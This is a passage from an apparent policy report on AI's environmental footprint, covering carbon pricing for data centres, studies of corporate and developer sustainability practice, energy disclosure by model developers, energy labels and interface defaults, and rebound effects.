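CERRE's *From Gridlock to Grid Asset* (2025) reports that differences in power prices, grid capacity and planning rules sometimes already shift data centres within Europe towards the Nordic countries. Such moves can lower emissions, as the figures for Sweden suggest. Lawyers working for Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, argue that governments should include data centres in electricity price relief, which Bitkom considers necessary to keep them in Europe. Gupta and colleagues oppose compensating data centres for the carbon cost in their electricity unless they meet very strict standards, because cheap power during a building boom could lock in inefficient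 sites for decades.

#### What a carbon price leaves out

| Measure | Computing outside the EU | Limit on total use | Water and materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment for all systems | Covered if the law follows the model into the EU market | None | Could include both |
| Minimum renewable share for training | Covered if the law binds the developer | None | May increase water use |
| Caps by usefulness | Covered if the law follows the model | Yes | Indirectly, through less computing |
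| EU carbon price | Not covered without a charge at the border | Caps emissions, not electricity | Not covered |

A carbon price doesn't help the farmers in Aragón, because a solar-powered data centre pays almost no carbon cost however much water it takes. It also does little about waste that doesn't show up in the electricity bill. Gupta and colleagues cite research that found Dutch data centres running at about a third of their electrical capacity on average. Customers who rent space often reserve more power than they use, and the operator has to reserve that power from the grid. A charge per tonne emitted doesn't make customers give up the power they don't use, but a duty to report their actual use might.

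Kunkel and colleagues want the EU to cover computing abroad by extending its border charge, which makes importers pay for emissions from producing goods such as steel, to hardware and digital services. But digital services can't be weighed at customs, and most providers publish no energy figures, so the charge would be hard to calculate. Gupta and colleagues expect carbon pricing to make many reporting duties obsolete. That may hold for electricity generated in the EU, but a charge on imported computing would need the audited figures that Gupta and colleagues ask for elsewhere in their report.

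Relying on the carbon price also means relying on governments to keep it. Frontier Economics (2026) reports that the chemical industry and several EU member states have suggested weakening the planned rise in the price, or even abandoning emissions trading, ahead of a review due in the second half of 2026. AI's electricity demand could add to that pressure. The Kiel Institute, a German economic research body, estimates that the EU's AI plans could require as much electricity as Poland by 2030, according to Clean Energy Wire's *EU’s AI data centre ambitions could put climate targets at risk*. If fossil fuels supplied part of that electricity, power stations would need more allowances, and the price would rise for steelmakers and chemical plants too. Design rules that limit AI's electricity use may do little to cut emissions directly under a fixed cap, but they could make it easier for governments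 to keep the cap.

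## Do developers and companies act on the principle?

Whether AI needs stronger legal duties depends partly on what developers already do without them. Crédit Agricole reports that its data teams give carbon the same weight as cost, and many other companies have adopted sustainability charters. But a company can adopt a principle without changing how it builds its systems.

### What would count as evidence

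To show that sustainability by design changed how people build AI, researchers need to compare similar teams that have and haven't adopted the principle, or the same team before and after adopting it. They also need an outcome that doesn't rely on self-reporting, such as metered electricity per task or which model a team deployed.

A before-and-after comparison would mislead, because the electricity used per AI task has been falling everywhere. A company that adopted the principle in 2024 would have seen its figures improve by 2026 even if the policy had no effect. The cleanest design is a randomized experiment. Suppose a large company has 80 teams about to choose a model, and it randomly selects 40 to complete a sustainability impact assessment first. If 60% of those teams then pick the small model, compared with 30% of the others, an experiment of this size would detect the difference about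 four times in five. The Dutch bank with more than 140 software architects could probably run such a trial on its own projects.

Nobody seems to have published a study like this on AI's environmental footprint. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle matters such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, but does not name the environment among its topics. Only two of the studies used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on energy information, but its 365 participants were British users choosing between two chatbots, not developers. The available evidence on developers and companies is mostly what they tell researchers and what they publish.

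### Companies that buy AI

*How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (Sampatsing, Vos and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 11 people at 10 organisations in the Netherlands between April and June 2024. The organisations included two banks, two consultancies, a semiconductor company, a humanitarian charity and three AI firms with at most ten employees. All ten organisations used ready-made tools from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and four interviewees also worked with AI software that their organisations had built.

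| Question | Answers from the 11 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Main reason for adopting AI | 9 named efficiency, meaning savings of time and money |
| Monitoring of environmental effects | 1 monitored carbon; 4 others counted tokens |
| Steps to reduce the impact | 6 reported none |
| Influence of the EU's AI Act | 1 took it into account |
| Corporate sustainability reporting | 6 said that their company complied |

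The other five interviewees took some steps. Three avoided using AI where a simpler tool would do, and two chose smaller models for easy tasks. Better prompts, caching, reusing existing solutions and choosing where a model runs were each mentioned by one interviewee. Several said they had not got to sustainability yet. One product owner said the team would turn to it once the product met its user, business and technical requirements, whereas sustainability by design means considering it from the start.

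All 11 interviewees knew that AI harms the environment. Sampatsing and colleagues recommend raising awareness in industry, but their interviews suggest that lack of awareness did not hold these companies back. Interviewees named more practical obstacles. Five complained that the big AI providers disclose too little, three said that sustainability had a lower priority than other goals, and one had no budget for it. One consultant described a gap between the sustainability staff, who know what should change, and the IT staff, who would have to make the changes.

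The only company that monitored its carbon was a bank, and like some others it took no steps to reduce its emissions. Its AI board had judged the environmental impact very small, although the bank's head of sustainable IT disagreed. The board may have been right about everyday chat. If 20,000 employees each sent ten prompts per working day at Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, they would use about 10,600 kWh a year, emitting 4.2 tonnes of CO2 on a grid at 400 grams per kWh. Longer tasks, AI agents and models that the bank trains itself could raise that figure many times over, so the board would need to repeat a judgement made in 2024.

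#### Why the answer about the AI Act says little

Ten of the 11 interviewees said the AI Act had no effect on how they used AI. The eleventh kept the Act in mind because it restricts some uses, but didn't know about its environmental provisions. Sampatsing and colleagues suggest that current regulations are not very effective at promoting Green AI. That conclusion was premature for the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, after the last interview. Its duty to document energy use began a year later and falls on developers of general-purpose models, whereas most of these organisations only use such models. The interviews therefore show that these companies did not prepare early for the Act.

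The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive is a better test because it already applied to large companies in 2024. The head of sustainable IT at the bank welcomed it because it strengthened his department's position. But a manager at a consultancy said the company did not report the impact of individual projects, so its report couldn't have guided the choice of a model.

#### How far 11 interviews can take us

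Sampatsing and colleagues found that one organisation in 11 monitors its impact. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. Their sample was not random, because they recruited through their own contacts and those of Accenture, the consulting firm where Vos works. The interviewees included a green IT consultant and a head of sustainable IT. People in such jobs probably work at companies that do more than average, and interviewees tend to present their employers favourably. Both biases should make companies look greener than they are, which makes the low numbers more believable.

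Sampatsing and colleagues had difficulty recruiting the 15 or so interviewees they wanted, because they had to turn away volunteers who didn't know enough about how their company chose AI or considered its environmental impact.

### People who build AI systems

The people who build AI report doing more. De Martino and colleagues interviewed eight machine learning practitioners, then surveyed 203 others through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research.

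Among the 203 respondents, 66.5% said their teams optimise processor use to save energy, and 57% said they use cloud services instead of their own servers. Only 5.9% reduce the size of their data sets, and 3.4% had taken none of the listed measures. CodeCarbon was the most widely used environmental tool, at 34%, and 22% had never used any sustainability tool.

These figures come from an unusually interested group. De Martino and colleagues screened people before the main survey and excluded half of the first 300 recruits because they lacked experience with machine learning or knowledge of sustainability. The share of all practitioners who have used CodeCarbon is presumably well below 34%, and having used it once doesn't mean using it on every project.

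The figure for tools overstates environmental practice, because De Martino and colleagues define sustainability broadly. Someone who has checked a model for bias but never measured its electricity use counts among the 78% who have used a sustainability tool. The most popular tool, at 41%, was Microsoft's Fairlearn, which tests models for bias. After CodeCarbon, the next most common environmental tool was a function for reading a processor's power use, at 13%.

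De Martino and colleagues ran the survey in two waves, in August 2023 and January 2025. Nearly half of the first group came from Africa, so the researchers recruited from other regions for the second wave. Any difference between the waves could come from geography, so the survey can't show whether practice improved.

#### The barriers they name

| Barrier | Share of the 203 respondents |
|---|---|
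| No government incentives | 36% |
| No established methods | 35% |
| Lack of motivation | 33% |
| No software frameworks | 32% |
| No metrics | 31% |
| Little publicity from companies | 28% |
| No incentives from customers | 28% |
| Too few courses | 26% |
| Lack of ethical trust in machine learning | 20% |
| No problems | 6% |

No barrier stood out, and none troubled a majority of respondents. Some added in their own words that sustainable methods slow development, can make models less accurate and lack funding. One interviewee, a machine learning engineer from Brazil, thought that companies pursue green projects for their brand and that strict environmental laws make them take the subject seriously.

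Some of these complaints are about a lack of things that already exist. Tools such as CodeCarbon and specifications such as AFNOR's were available by the second wave, so the third of practitioners who lack methods may do so because nobody at work has introduced them to any. If so, a new framework would not help them much. The same may be true of metrics, although measurement is unsettled when a company uses someone else's model.

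A sustainability requirement is harder to overlook than a tool, but few companies seem to have one. De Martino and colleagues cite an estimate by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, that under 10% of large global companies included sustainability in their software requirements in 2024. Gartner expected this share to reach 30% by 2027.

### Would thrift produce the same answers?

A team that cared only about money would give many of the same answers as a team that cared about the climate, because processors cost money by the hour and using them efficiently saves both electricity and money. The interviewees were open about this. One said he would accept a model two percentage points less accurate if it needed half the memory, because he then wouldn't need a bigger machine. Another, who worked on drones, valued a decision system that drew less power because the drones could fly for longer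 and the operator might need fewer of them.

| Practice | Share of respondents | Does it also save money? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising processor use | 66.5% | Yes |
| Cloud services instead of own servers | 57% | Often |
| Reducing model size | 36% | Yes |
| Using pre-trained models | 31% | Yes |
| Stopping training at the desired accuracy | 23% | Yes |
| Reducing the data set | 5.9% | Yes, but accuracy may suffer |
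| Choosing a region or hour with cleaner electricity | Not among the 19 approaches in the study | Not necessarily |

The last row is the most informative. De Martino and colleagues collected 19 approaches from the interviews and the survey, and none of them involves choosing where or when to run a model according to how clean the electricity is. In the Dutch study, one of 11 interviewees mentioned this option. A cleaner location cuts emissions but doesn't reliably lower the bill.

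To separate the two motives, researchers could look at choices where the cheaper option is the dirtier one. Suppose a training job needs 50,000 kWh. In one region, electricity costs €0.08 per kWh and emissions are 400 grams per kWh. In another, the figures are €0.10 and 57 grams. Running the job in the cleaner region costs €1,000 more and avoids about 17 tonnes of emissions, or €58 per tonne. A team that considers only its budget would always choose the first region. If teams with a sustainability policy chose the second more often than teams without one, the policy would be the likely reason. Cloud companies have records of where their customers run such jobs, so researchers could do this study without asking teams about their values.

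The barriers are consistent with this. A measure that already pays for itself needs no government incentive, so the 36% who want incentives are probably thinking of measures that cost money or save too little to justify an engineer's time.

Why a team saves electricity matters for judging what a new principle or law would add, though it makes no difference to the atmosphere. If two thirds of these teams already optimise their processors to save money, a duty to do so would change little for them. The test of the principle would be cases like the mail-sorting company's, where the larger model wastes electricity but saves staff time worth a hundred times as much.

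Studies of program code, such as the search of open-source projects for energy-saving tactics, do not rely on developers' own accounts of what they do. But they do not reliably show whether developers meant to save energy, because developers may choose a lighter algorithm only to make a program run faster.

### What companies publish

Outsiders can check whether a company discloses its energy use, and publishing a figure saves no money, so cost-cutting doesn't explain it. Disclosure is still an imperfect sign of sustainable design, because a developer can design carefully without publishing anything, or publish a large figure and change nothing. But a developer who has never calculated a footprint can't have compared options on that basis, and a published figure at least shows that someone did the calculation.

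In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025, using a list kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. They counted disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy use or emissions, and as indirect if the developer released the model itself or enough training details for others to estimate them.

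From 2010 to 2018, no developer on the list disclosed directly, and outsiders could make an estimate for 17% of the models. Transparency then improved, with direct disclosure peaking in 2022 at 10% of that year's notable models. Transparency fell sharply after that, and by the first quarter of 2025 most new notable models again came with no usable information. Luccioni and colleagues link the decline to the commercial race that followed the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

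Part of the fall may come from a change in who builds notable models. If universities used to publish their footprints and companies never did, the share would fall as companies took over, even if no developer became more secretive. Indirect disclosure is also weak evidence of environmental intentions, because developers release models openly for many reasons. Neither point helps someone who wants to choose a model by its footprint. In May 2025, models with no disclosure of either kind handled 84% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, while models with direct disclosure handled only 2%.

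#### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these cover the energy use, carbon emissions and water use of the final training run of a company's flagship model. Ten of the 13, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon and Mistral AI, disclosed none of the key environmental information. IBM and the American company Writer disclosed energy and water use, and Meta disclosed emissions.

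Wan and colleagues gave a point even to a company that said it lacked the information and named the supplier that had it, so a developer that trains on rented machines could have earned the point without metering anything.

Google and Mistral AI are among the ten, although both published detailed footprints in 2025. The index covers the training of a company's current flagship model. Google's study covered the energy used by a single prompt, and Mistral AI's covered its older Large 2. A company can therefore be unusually open about one part of its footprint and still score zero here. The finding does not show that ten of 13 companies disclose nothing about the environment, but it does concern the figure that a developer is best placed to know.

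The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this drop is a poor measure of change because Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators as they were, replaced 55 with new ones and made several of the others stricter. A better sign of decline is that some companies stopped reporting information they had once given. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported in 2024 that training its model had taken between 570,000 and 760,000 kWh, but in 2025 it gave no figure for its new flagship model.

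The index's 2023 and 2024 editions also come close to a before-and-after test. Both used the same 100 indicators, but in 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of searching for public information themselves. Companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, and the mean score rose from 37 to 58. So a specific request from a known outsider, with a public ranking attached, changed what companies disclosed. The effect did not last by itself, as only seven companies submitted reports in 2025, down from fourteen in 2024. Some of those that declined said they were too busy or were not AI developers.

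#### Small developers

Large companies are a minority of those who publish models. Hugging Face added a field for training emissions to its model pages in 2022, and Wang and colleagues found it on 2,422 of more than two million pages, about 0.12%. Fewer than 200 other pages gave energy or emissions details in their descriptions. Many of the reported values were inconsistent or plainly wrong.

That share understates developers' willingness to report, because many pages hold copies or converted versions of existing models that involved no new training. If only one page in ten held a newly trained model, the share among newly trained models would be about 1.2%. That is still tiny, given that the field has existed for years and a free tool, CodeCarbon, can help to fill it in. A third of the practitioners surveyed by De Martino and colleagues had used CodeCarbon, so either they are far from typical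 or most people who measure emissions don't publish the result.

| Evidence | What counts as disclosure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luccioni and colleagues, notable models of 2022 | Developer reports energy or emissions | 10%, the highest of any year |
| Luccioni and colleagues, use of OpenRouter in May 2025 | The same | 2% of text processed |
| Wan and colleagues, 13 large developers in 2025 | Energy, carbon or water for training the flagship model | 3 of 13 |
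| Wang and colleagues, Hugging Face pages | Emissions field on the model's page | About 0.12% |

More developers have probably calculated their energy use now that the AI Act requires them to document it, but these counts would miss those figures because they are based on public documents. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice scored slightly higher on the 2025 index than non-signatories, but the difference came mostly from information such as usage policies rather than reporting on resources.

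### What older principles achieved

Research on other principles offers some of the controlled evidence that is missing here. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics for people who work with computers. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios and asked how they would respond. They told some participants to consider the code first, but found no effect on those participants' answers.

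An experiment of this size could miss a modest effect. If about half of the 168 participants were in each group, a single yes-or-no scenario would reliably reveal only gaps of about 20 percentage points or more, although the 11 scenarios together would reveal smaller ones. The participants also read the code once and answered questions about invented situations, and a code that shapes a profession over twenty years might work differently. However, *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several further studies in support of the view that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) suggests this is because such codes often give no guidance that people could act on.

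In the same experiment, participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say that they would do the same, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a website that summarises software research. The sample was very small and the stories were not randomly assigned, so people who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with.

A charter that commits a company to sustainable AI is much like the ACM code, and there is little reason to expect it to have more effect. McNamara and colleagues did not test procedures that give developers a specific task, such as filling in a comparison of two models before releasing either. Their result counts against relying on statements of principle, but it does not weaken the case for a sustainability impact assessment.

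#### Data protection and fairness

Data protection by design is the closest legal precedent, but the evidence on it is limited. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners in Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and other European countries often traced their knowledge of privacy to the GDPR. Privacy also came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank the principles of responsible AI. A law with large fines can evidently make practitioners pay attention to a subject. But these findings cover what practitioners think, not whether systems now collect less data. They also don't separate the effect of Article 25 from that of the rest of the regulation, including its penalties. They therefore neither confirm nor refute Bygrave's doubts about whether the article would influence development.

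The history of fairness testing, which checks whether a system treats groups of people differently, is better documented. Up to about 2022, most practitioners in the reviewed studies did no such testing, or did it informally after a scandal. Since 2023, more of them have described regular procedures, dedicated jobs and tools. Deng and colleagues also cite a study in which the same 26 practitioners, interviewed in 2020 and again in 2023, reported a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. All of this is self-reported, and behaviour can get worse while awareness rises, as when direct environmental disclosure fell during the same years that practitioners described themselves as more aware of responsible AI.

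The most useful comparison for sustainability is with finance, recruitment and healthcare, where laws on privacy and discrimination already apply. Organisations there often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the time or expertise for it, and the testing stayed improvised. Practices that did become routine usually had more concrete support or incentives. Some developers habitually tested for fairness when their employer supported the tools, and some employees kept careful records of model evaluations because their performance targets included them.

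Electricity use is easier to measure than fairness, and cutting it often saves money. But companies don't face the pressure over electricity use that they face over fairness when rejected job applicants complain or sue. Where a more sustainable choice also saves money, a company may need little more than to measure its electricity use and have someone check the figures. For other choices, experience with fairness testing suggests that a compulsory assessment would quickly produce documents, but would change which model a company chooses only where a named person had the time to compare models and the authority to reject the larger one.

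## Do energy labels and interface defaults change what people use?

Even if a company gives someone the authority to reject the larger model, it can lose much of the saving through the design of its interface. Interface designers decide which model answers by default, whether that model reasons at length, whether AI output appears unasked, and whether users see an energy figure. Suppose a search engine handles a billion searches a day and shows an AI answer above every list of results. At 0.24 Wh per answer, Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt, the answers would use 240 megawatt-hours a day. In less than two days, they would use as much electricity as the GPUs did in BLOOM's final training run. If only one user in ten would have asked for an AI answer, the default accounts for nine tenths of that electricity. Search engines can reuse stored answers to common questions, so the real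 figure would be lower.

### An energy label on the choice of model

*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* gives the clearest evidence on labels. The researchers asked 365 British employees to choose between two fictional chatbots with the same name, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. A control group of 192 saw only the stars. The other 173 also saw an energy grade from A to G, like the one on European household appliances, with an F for the five-star chatbot and a B for the three-star one.

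The energy grade raised the share of participants choosing the three-star model from 4.7% to 39.3%. The odds of choosing it (the number who chose it divided by the number who did not) were 12.89 times as high with the label (95% confidence interval 6.11 to 27.17), although the share itself rose only about eightfold. Few design changes change the choices of a third of users, but the starting share was very low because people without the label had no reason to pick a worse-rated product at the same price.

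People with stronger environmental attitudes were more likely than others to choose the three-star model when they saw the energy grade, but not when they saw only stars, which gave them no way to act on their views. Even with the grade shown, a majority chose the F-rated model. If that model used ten times as much energy per prompt as the three-star model, the label would have cut average energy per prompt by about a third.

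The unintended effect in the title was on how people judged the answers. Both chatbots ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, which participants weren't told. Yet people who had chosen the three-star version were less satisfied (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). The paper calls this a placebo effect, in which people perceived the answers as weaker because they expected them to be. But participants picked their own model, so the two groups may already have differed. Someone who distrusts AI might both care more about its energy use and give it lower marks. An experiment that assigned the ratings at random could separate these explanations. In either case, a company that added such a label might see satisfaction fall and remove it.

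The researchers also expected that choosing the greener model might make people feel entitled to use it more. They found no significant difference in use, with a median of 4.5 prompts for the B-rated model and 4 for the F-rated one. But their test had only about a 5% chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, and a single ten-minute session can't show anything about habits.

### When the greener option is slower or weaker

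Choosing the B-rated chatbot had no drawback that participants could notice, because its answers were equally good. In *When LLMs Slow Down*, Kim, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a noticeable drawback, slower responses. They gave 89 American computer science students a working chatbot with a default mode and five "eco modes", each slower than the one before. The delays imitated what happens when a provider handles more requests together, uses fewer chips and sends work to a data centre with cleaner electricity.

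| Mode | Time to write each token, compared with the default | Mean satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Eco mode 1 | 1.9 times | 3.64 |
| Eco mode 2 | 3.8 times | 3.03 |
| Eco mode 3 | 4.8 times | 2.76 |
| Eco mode 4 | 6.0 times | 2.35 |
| Eco mode 5 | 10.3 times | 2.06 |

Students chose the first eco mode over the default about 45% of the time, but chose the fifth less than 5% of the time. Those who recognised the carbon saving or had strong environmental values were more likely to choose an eco mode, though the link with values weakened as the delays grew. 65% said they were unlikely to use such a system regularly, and 22% said they were likely to. These students were taking an ethics course and could see the word "eco" in the menu, so ordinary users would probably be less patient.

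For live conversation, using a small model is a better way to save energy than delaying responses, because small models usually also answer faster. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* suggests that designers advertise this speed so that the efficient option seems like less of a sacrifice.

For *From Perception to Action*, Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 77 people, most with technical or academic backgrounds. Of these, 69% liked the idea of an energy-efficient mode, but only 39% would choose one if it performed worse. The team then gave 11 people a chatbot to use for five days. It had three modes (Energy-efficient, Balanced and Performance) and showed an energy estimate for each reply and a running total. The participants used the Energy-efficient mode for 56% of their 278 prompts.

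Patkar and colleagues estimate that these choices used 165 Wh, 47% less than the 309 Wh that the same prompts would have used in Performance mode. That comparison has no control group and assumes that people would otherwise have used the strongest model for everything. By the study's energy coefficients, the same prompts would have used about 42 Wh in Balanced mode, about a quarter of what participants used, so whether their choices saved energy depends on which default they are compared with. A quarter of the prompts ran in Performance mode and accounted for 89% of the energy.

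This is a strong argument for choosing the default carefully, but it rests on calculations rather than observed behavior. None of these three studies gave some users an efficient default and others a powerful one. A company with millions of users could run that experiment in a week. It would need to measure both which model people start with and how often they switch to the stronger one.

### Running totals and reminders

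Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025) built *GPTFootprint*, a browser extension that shows people, beside ChatGPT, how much energy and water their use adds up to, in hours of a light bulb and cups of water. It also suggests a break after every seven queries. Nine students used it for a week. They said they had learned a lot, and several felt guilty, but one said the extension was not "upsetting enough to swear off ChatGPT altogether". Their total number of queries rose by 18.6%. Four students asked more, four asked fewer and one asked the same number. One student's use rose by 1,500% because of writing that had to be done, so the total is weak evidence of the extension's effect. The study does show that awareness can rise without a fall in use.

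*From Awareness to Action?* (2026) reports a better-controlled test on an AI learning platform. Students who saw their CO2 emissions in real time had lower emissions and used fewer tokens per prompt than those who didn't. Using fewer tokens per prompt saves energy only if students didn't also send more prompts.

Oregon State University's *Design tweaks promote responsible AI use, environmental protection, research shows* describes a study in which messages about the environment raised users' trust but tended not to change their intention to use AI responsibly. A company could therefore gain goodwill from a green message without reducing its electricity use.

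Code assistants often suggest completions as a programmer types, without being asked. *Green My LLM* (Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy, 2024) simulates developers' use of GitHub Copilot to study what affects its energy consumption, including whether suggestions appear automatically or only on request. If a programmer keeps one suggestion in four, the electricity used to generate the other three is wasted. Turning off automatic suggestions would avoid that waste, but the programmer would miss some useful suggestions they wouldn't have thought to request.

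Some programmers have made their own carbon meters. Lucks (2026), in *Reducing Energy Consumption With Vibe Coding*, interviews Gaëtan Wittebolle, a French developer who wrote Claude Carbon, a tool that calculates the emissions from his use of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. A developer who builds such a tool is unusually interested in his emissions, so his experience would be weak evidence of how other programmers would react to one.

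### Interfaces that push use up

Many current products do the opposite of what these researchers tried. *Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collects 90 screenshots of new AI features in 53 programs and apps that had previously worked without generative AI, and groups the designs by how they steer people towards those features.

The most visible way to promote AI features is to give them prominent positions on the screen. In the note-taking program Notion, AI features filled nearly a third of a toolbar. Adobe's Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in both side toolbars, the menu bar, a pop-up hint and the text-selection menu. Some apps also exempted AI from their usual rules. Snapchat kept its assistant at the top of the list of conversations, even for people who never wrote to it, while unused chats with friends moved down.

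Other designs made it harder to work without AI. In Notion, pressing the space bar could open the assistant, while other commands needed a less common key, so people could easily open it by accident. The search engine Qwant put its ordinary results below a large box of AI text. The sports app Strava added AI comments to users' activities without a way to turn them off. Where people could refuse, the button often offered only "maybe later". Beignon and colleagues also criticise sparkle icons and names such as "Copilot", which present AI as magic or as a helpful colleague and draw attention away from its errors and resource use.

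The collection shows that these designs exist, but not how common they are or how much they raise use. Beignon and colleagues gathered examples from apps they and their contacts used and from responses to calls on social media. They deliberately give no percentages, did not measure energy, and note that some interfaces had changed before publication. They also don't claim that designers intend harm. A prominent button may simply help people find a useful feature.

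The case against unwanted AI answers that run automatically is stronger than the case against a prominent AI button, because the answers use electricity whether or not anyone reads them. Beignon and colleagues suggest making companies responsible, at every update, for letting people keep using a service as before without a larger footprint. Anyone who wanted AI could still ask for it. The rule would also complement the right to an efficient default model that Gupta and colleagues propose, since even an efficient model wastes electricity when nobody wants its answer.

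### Slow AI as a list of product decisions

The five principles in Utz's paper would reverse these defaults, and at least one existing product goes against each principle. A product team could turn the principles into the following decisions.

| Principle | Design that Utz criticises | Decision for a product team |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Suggestions that appear in documents and email unasked | Run AI only on request, and point to a calculator or a web search where that would do |
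| Sufficiency | Four images for every prompt in the image generator Midjourney | Produce one image, or a one-sentence answer, and offer more |
| Selectivity over retention | ChatGPT keeps conversations until the user deletes them | Delete results after a set number of days unless the user saves them |
| Material visibility | No energy or water figure where people type | Show an estimate beside the request |
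| Friction as affordance | A button that generates a new answer in one click | Ask the user to revise the prompt before trying again |

Sufficiency probably offers the most reliable saving, because it reduces computation even if users never think about energy. Suppose each image has an even chance of satisfying the user. A program that generates one image at a time will make two on average, while a program that generates four at a time will make slightly more than four. Generating one at a time therefore takes about half the computation, though the user may have to wait for a second or third attempt.

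Keeping fewer old results probably saves much less energy. If a 20-terabyte hard drive draws 10 watts, storing three copies of a one-megabyte image uses about 0.013 Wh a year. Those copies would take 18 years to use as much electricity as one median Gemini prompt. Video takes up far more space, and deleting old results may be good for privacy, but a team that wants to save energy has better places to start.

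Utz also proposes a measure called the restraint rate. Testers would collect prompts that a conventional tool could handle equally well, such as simple sums, and calculate the percentage for which the system declines, redirects the user or recommends not using AI. A system that turned everyone away would score 100%, so testers would also need to count how often it turns away people it could have helped. Much of the energy saving is also lost if a large model has to read each prompt before recommending a calculator, so the check should happen in the interface or in a very small model.

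Utz's paper argues for five design principles but does not test them with users. Utz wants the people who build the system to bear the burden, and warns that an interface could otherwise make users feel guilty without giving them a way to act. The students who tried GPTFootprint had much the same complaint, and some thought their own use was too small to matter.

### Small requests, uncertain figures and lost time

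Someone who sends ten median Gemini prompts a day uses only about 0.9 kWh a year, so an accurate label on such a prompt might reassure people more than it discourages them. But changing the default for 100 million such users would affect 88 gigawatt-hours a year. An efficient default is therefore worth choosing, even though each request uses too little energy to justify asking users to worry about every question. Labels are more useful for energy-intensive requests, such as video or extended reasoning, which can produce up to 50 times the emissions of a concise answer, according to BBC Science Focus' *These are the worst ChatGPT prompts for the environment, study claims*.

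Labels can also be wrong by a large factor. GPTFootprint counted every query as 2.9 Wh regardless of length, about 12 times Google's median. Kim, Lin and colleagues calculated that their first eco mode saved 12 grams of CO2 per query, ten times what Mistral AI reports for an entire reply. They had assumed that a default request has four GPUs to itself, but commercial providers already handle many requests together. For 1,217 queries a year, their estimated saving is 14.6 kg. At Google's location-based figure of 0.09 grams per query, the same queries would emit about 110 grams in total. A person who accepts a slower chatbot to save 14.6 kg may reasonably feel cheated on learning this.

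Familiar comparisons make figures easier to understand but no more accurate. Patkar and colleagues also asked their survey respondents how many ChatGPT prompts use as much energy as charging a phone. The paper's answer was 30 to 40, but the options were 20, 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so none was correct. Nearly half chose 20 or 50, which is within a factor of two and about as good as many expert estimates. A grade from A to G avoids false precision, provided that the ranking of the models is sound. But a grade for a model, like a figure per token, doesn't reflect the length of the answer.

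Pauses designed to discourage use also take people's time. At €30 an hour, a five-second pause costs about 4 cents, over 800 times the cost of the electricity for a median prompt at €0.20 per kWh, so pausing before every question would be hard to justify. For a video that takes 0.32 kWh, near the top of the range that Chung and colleagues measured, a five-second pause that stops one video in ten would cost about €2,800 per tonne of CO2 avoided, after subtracting the saving on electricity. A one-second confirmation that worked equally well would cost about €150 per tonne. A default takes no time from people who are happy with it.

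Patkar and colleagues warn that weaker answers from an efficient model could lead to repeated prompts and, in some cases, higher energy use than starting with the stronger model. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* can't test this, because both of its chatbots gave answers from the same model. If the small model uses a tenth of the large one's energy and dissatisfied users repeat the question once with the large one, the small model saves energy as long as fewer than 90% of questions are repeated. If it uses 60% as much, the limit is 40%. When the small model uses far less energy, then, the main drawbacks of making it the default are the user's lost time and the mistakes that nobody notices. A team could limit both by offering the stronger model in one click and recording how often people use it for each kind of task.

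## Do more efficient AI systems lower total consumption?

A more efficient AI product uses less energy per answer, but it may also be faster or cheaper, and people may then use it more. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it for coal in 1865. More efficient steam engines made coal power cheaper, so industry found new uses for it and burned more coal. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his view that it is "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption.

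Rebound is direct when people buy more of the service that became cheaper, as when a programmer asks a cheaper coding assistant for more code. It is indirect when they spend the savings on something else. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) gives the example of drivers who save on fuel and spend the money on flights. It also describes time rebound, in which a robot vacuum cleaner frees an hour that its owner might use to read or shop, and economy-wide effects, in which whole industries change. Some of these effects help the environment. For instance, technology companies' long-term contracts for renewable power have made new wind and solar farms less risky to build.

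### How to calculate rebound

The usual measure compares the energy people saved with the energy they expected to save:

Rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

Rebound is the share of an expected saving that is lost to increased consumption. At 0%, the whole saving is achieved, and at 100%, none of it is. Above 100%, total consumption rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox or "backfire". Rebound is often well below 100%. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every sector becomes 5% more energy-efficient. Rebound is 30% in the short run and 50% in the long run, so energy use still falls, by 3.5% and 2.5% respectively.

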